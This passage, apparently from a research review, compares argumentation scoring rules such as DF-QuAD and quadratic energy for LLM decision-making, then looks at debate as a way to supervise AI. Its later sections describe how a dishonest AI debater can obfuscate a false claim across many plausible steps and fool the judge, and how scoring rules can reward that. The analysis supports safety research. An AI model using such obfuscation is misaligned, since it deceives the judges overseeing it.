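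Freedman and colleagues' main aim was to produce verdicts that a person could contest, rather than to improve accuracy, and they define two properties for this. An argument counts as "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and as "con" if the number is odd. Under the first property, raising a pro argument's base score must never lower the claim's strength, and raising a con argument's base score must never increase it. The second property applies the same rule to adding a new pro or con argument. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy satisfy both properties, and quadratic energy also satisfies versions with strict inequalities. In one of their examples, a user spots a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowers its base score from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrects the verdict from false to true. The strict versions matter to such a user because, under DF-QuAD, a justified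 correction may have no effect if another argument on the same side has strength 1.

Most later systems kept DF-QuAD. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses it in its main experiments to allow a direct comparison with ArgLLM. It allows any number of attackers and supporters, so its answers start to depend on how many weak arguments it takes to match a strong one. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) applies DF-QuAD to a separate tree for each option in a decision. *ArgLLM-App* (2026), an interactive version of ArgLLM in which users can add arguments, shows DF-QuAD scores but can work with other rules. *ARGORA* (2026) offers a choice of aggregation and influence functions. *PeerArg* (2024) applies both DF-QuAD and the MLP-based rule to peer review, and *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description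 Logics* uses quadratic energy for political debates.

In their August 2026 study, Cavatorta and Rago are unusual in choosing a rule for the principles it satisfies. They merge the graphs of an Israeli and a Palestinian citizen and count an agreement as acceptable to both if its strength exceeds 0.5. They prove that, under balance and strict monotonicity, an agreement passes this test if its supporters are stronger than its attackers and fails if its attackers are at least as strong. DF-QuAD lacks strict monotonicity, so they use quadratic energy instead.

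The theorem is sound, but the violation could hardly have arisen in Cavatorta and Rago's experiments. DF-QuAD breaks strict monotonicity only when some strength reaches 1. In one experiment the clause strengths were margins of preference that stay below 1, and in the other they came from base scores of 0.5 and poll figures such as 69%. A more practical objection is that DF-QuAD becomes nearly insensitive well before any strength reaches 1. An agreement with eight supporting and seven opposing clauses, each of strength 0.5, scores 0.502 under DF-QuAD and 0.6 under quadratic energy. Cavatorta and Rago ran only quadratic energy, so their data do not show which rule does better. Its ranking of 64 agreements correlated at 0.45 with the ranking inferred from survey respondents.

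The best evidence that a formula improves accuracy comes from *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. On 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, Qnt-Arg was right 78.4% of the time. A language model given the same arguments, links, ratings and initial estimate was right 75.1% of the time, so the formula used the graph more effectively. The gain over a specialised decision model that read only the debate was smaller, at 1.4 percentage points, or about 31 questions. When that model was at least 80% confident, applying the formula corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

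### Truth under best play

Most of the correct answers in that test record who prevailed, such as whether a reply changed someone's mind on an internet forum, which side won over more of the audience, or whether the petitioner won in the US Supreme Court. A rule that predicts these outcomes well may be good at predicting persuasion, but supervising AI through debate requires the honest side to win when both sides play as well as they can.

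No principle about strengths can guarantee that a verdict accepts true claims and rejects false ones. If two debates have the same graph and the same base scores, but one is about a true claim and the other about a false claim, anonymity requires the two claims to have equal strength. No threshold can then accept the true claim and reject the false one. A verdict can therefore distinguish true claims from false ones only through the arguments that the debaters find and the ratings that the evaluator gives them.

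*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, without either debater being able to tell which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't say which step to reject. To the judge, this looks like a long, valid argument.

A scoring rule can make this worse. Suppose the argument has 20 steps, each rated 0.95, and the graph records them as supporters of a claim that starts at 0.5. All four rules for attacks and supports give the claim a score above 0.99. Under strict monotonicity, a twenty-first step would raise the score further. But the conclusion depends on every step being right, and if the ratings are independent probabilities, the chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Multiplying the ratings removes the reward for making an argument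 longer, but it still gives a sound 20-step argument and an obfuscated one the same 36%.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the debate protocol rather than the scoring formula. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that its conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The estimator chooses the probabilities as part of the debate, under incentives designed to make them accurate, whereas systems that use scoring rules generally take the corresponding numbers from a language model's rating.

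Cavatorta and Rago acknowledge the same gap in their own setting, where people could hide their willingness to compromise or exaggerate the strength of their views. For now, they assume truthful input. A verdict rule for debates between systems trained to win cannot rely on that assumption.
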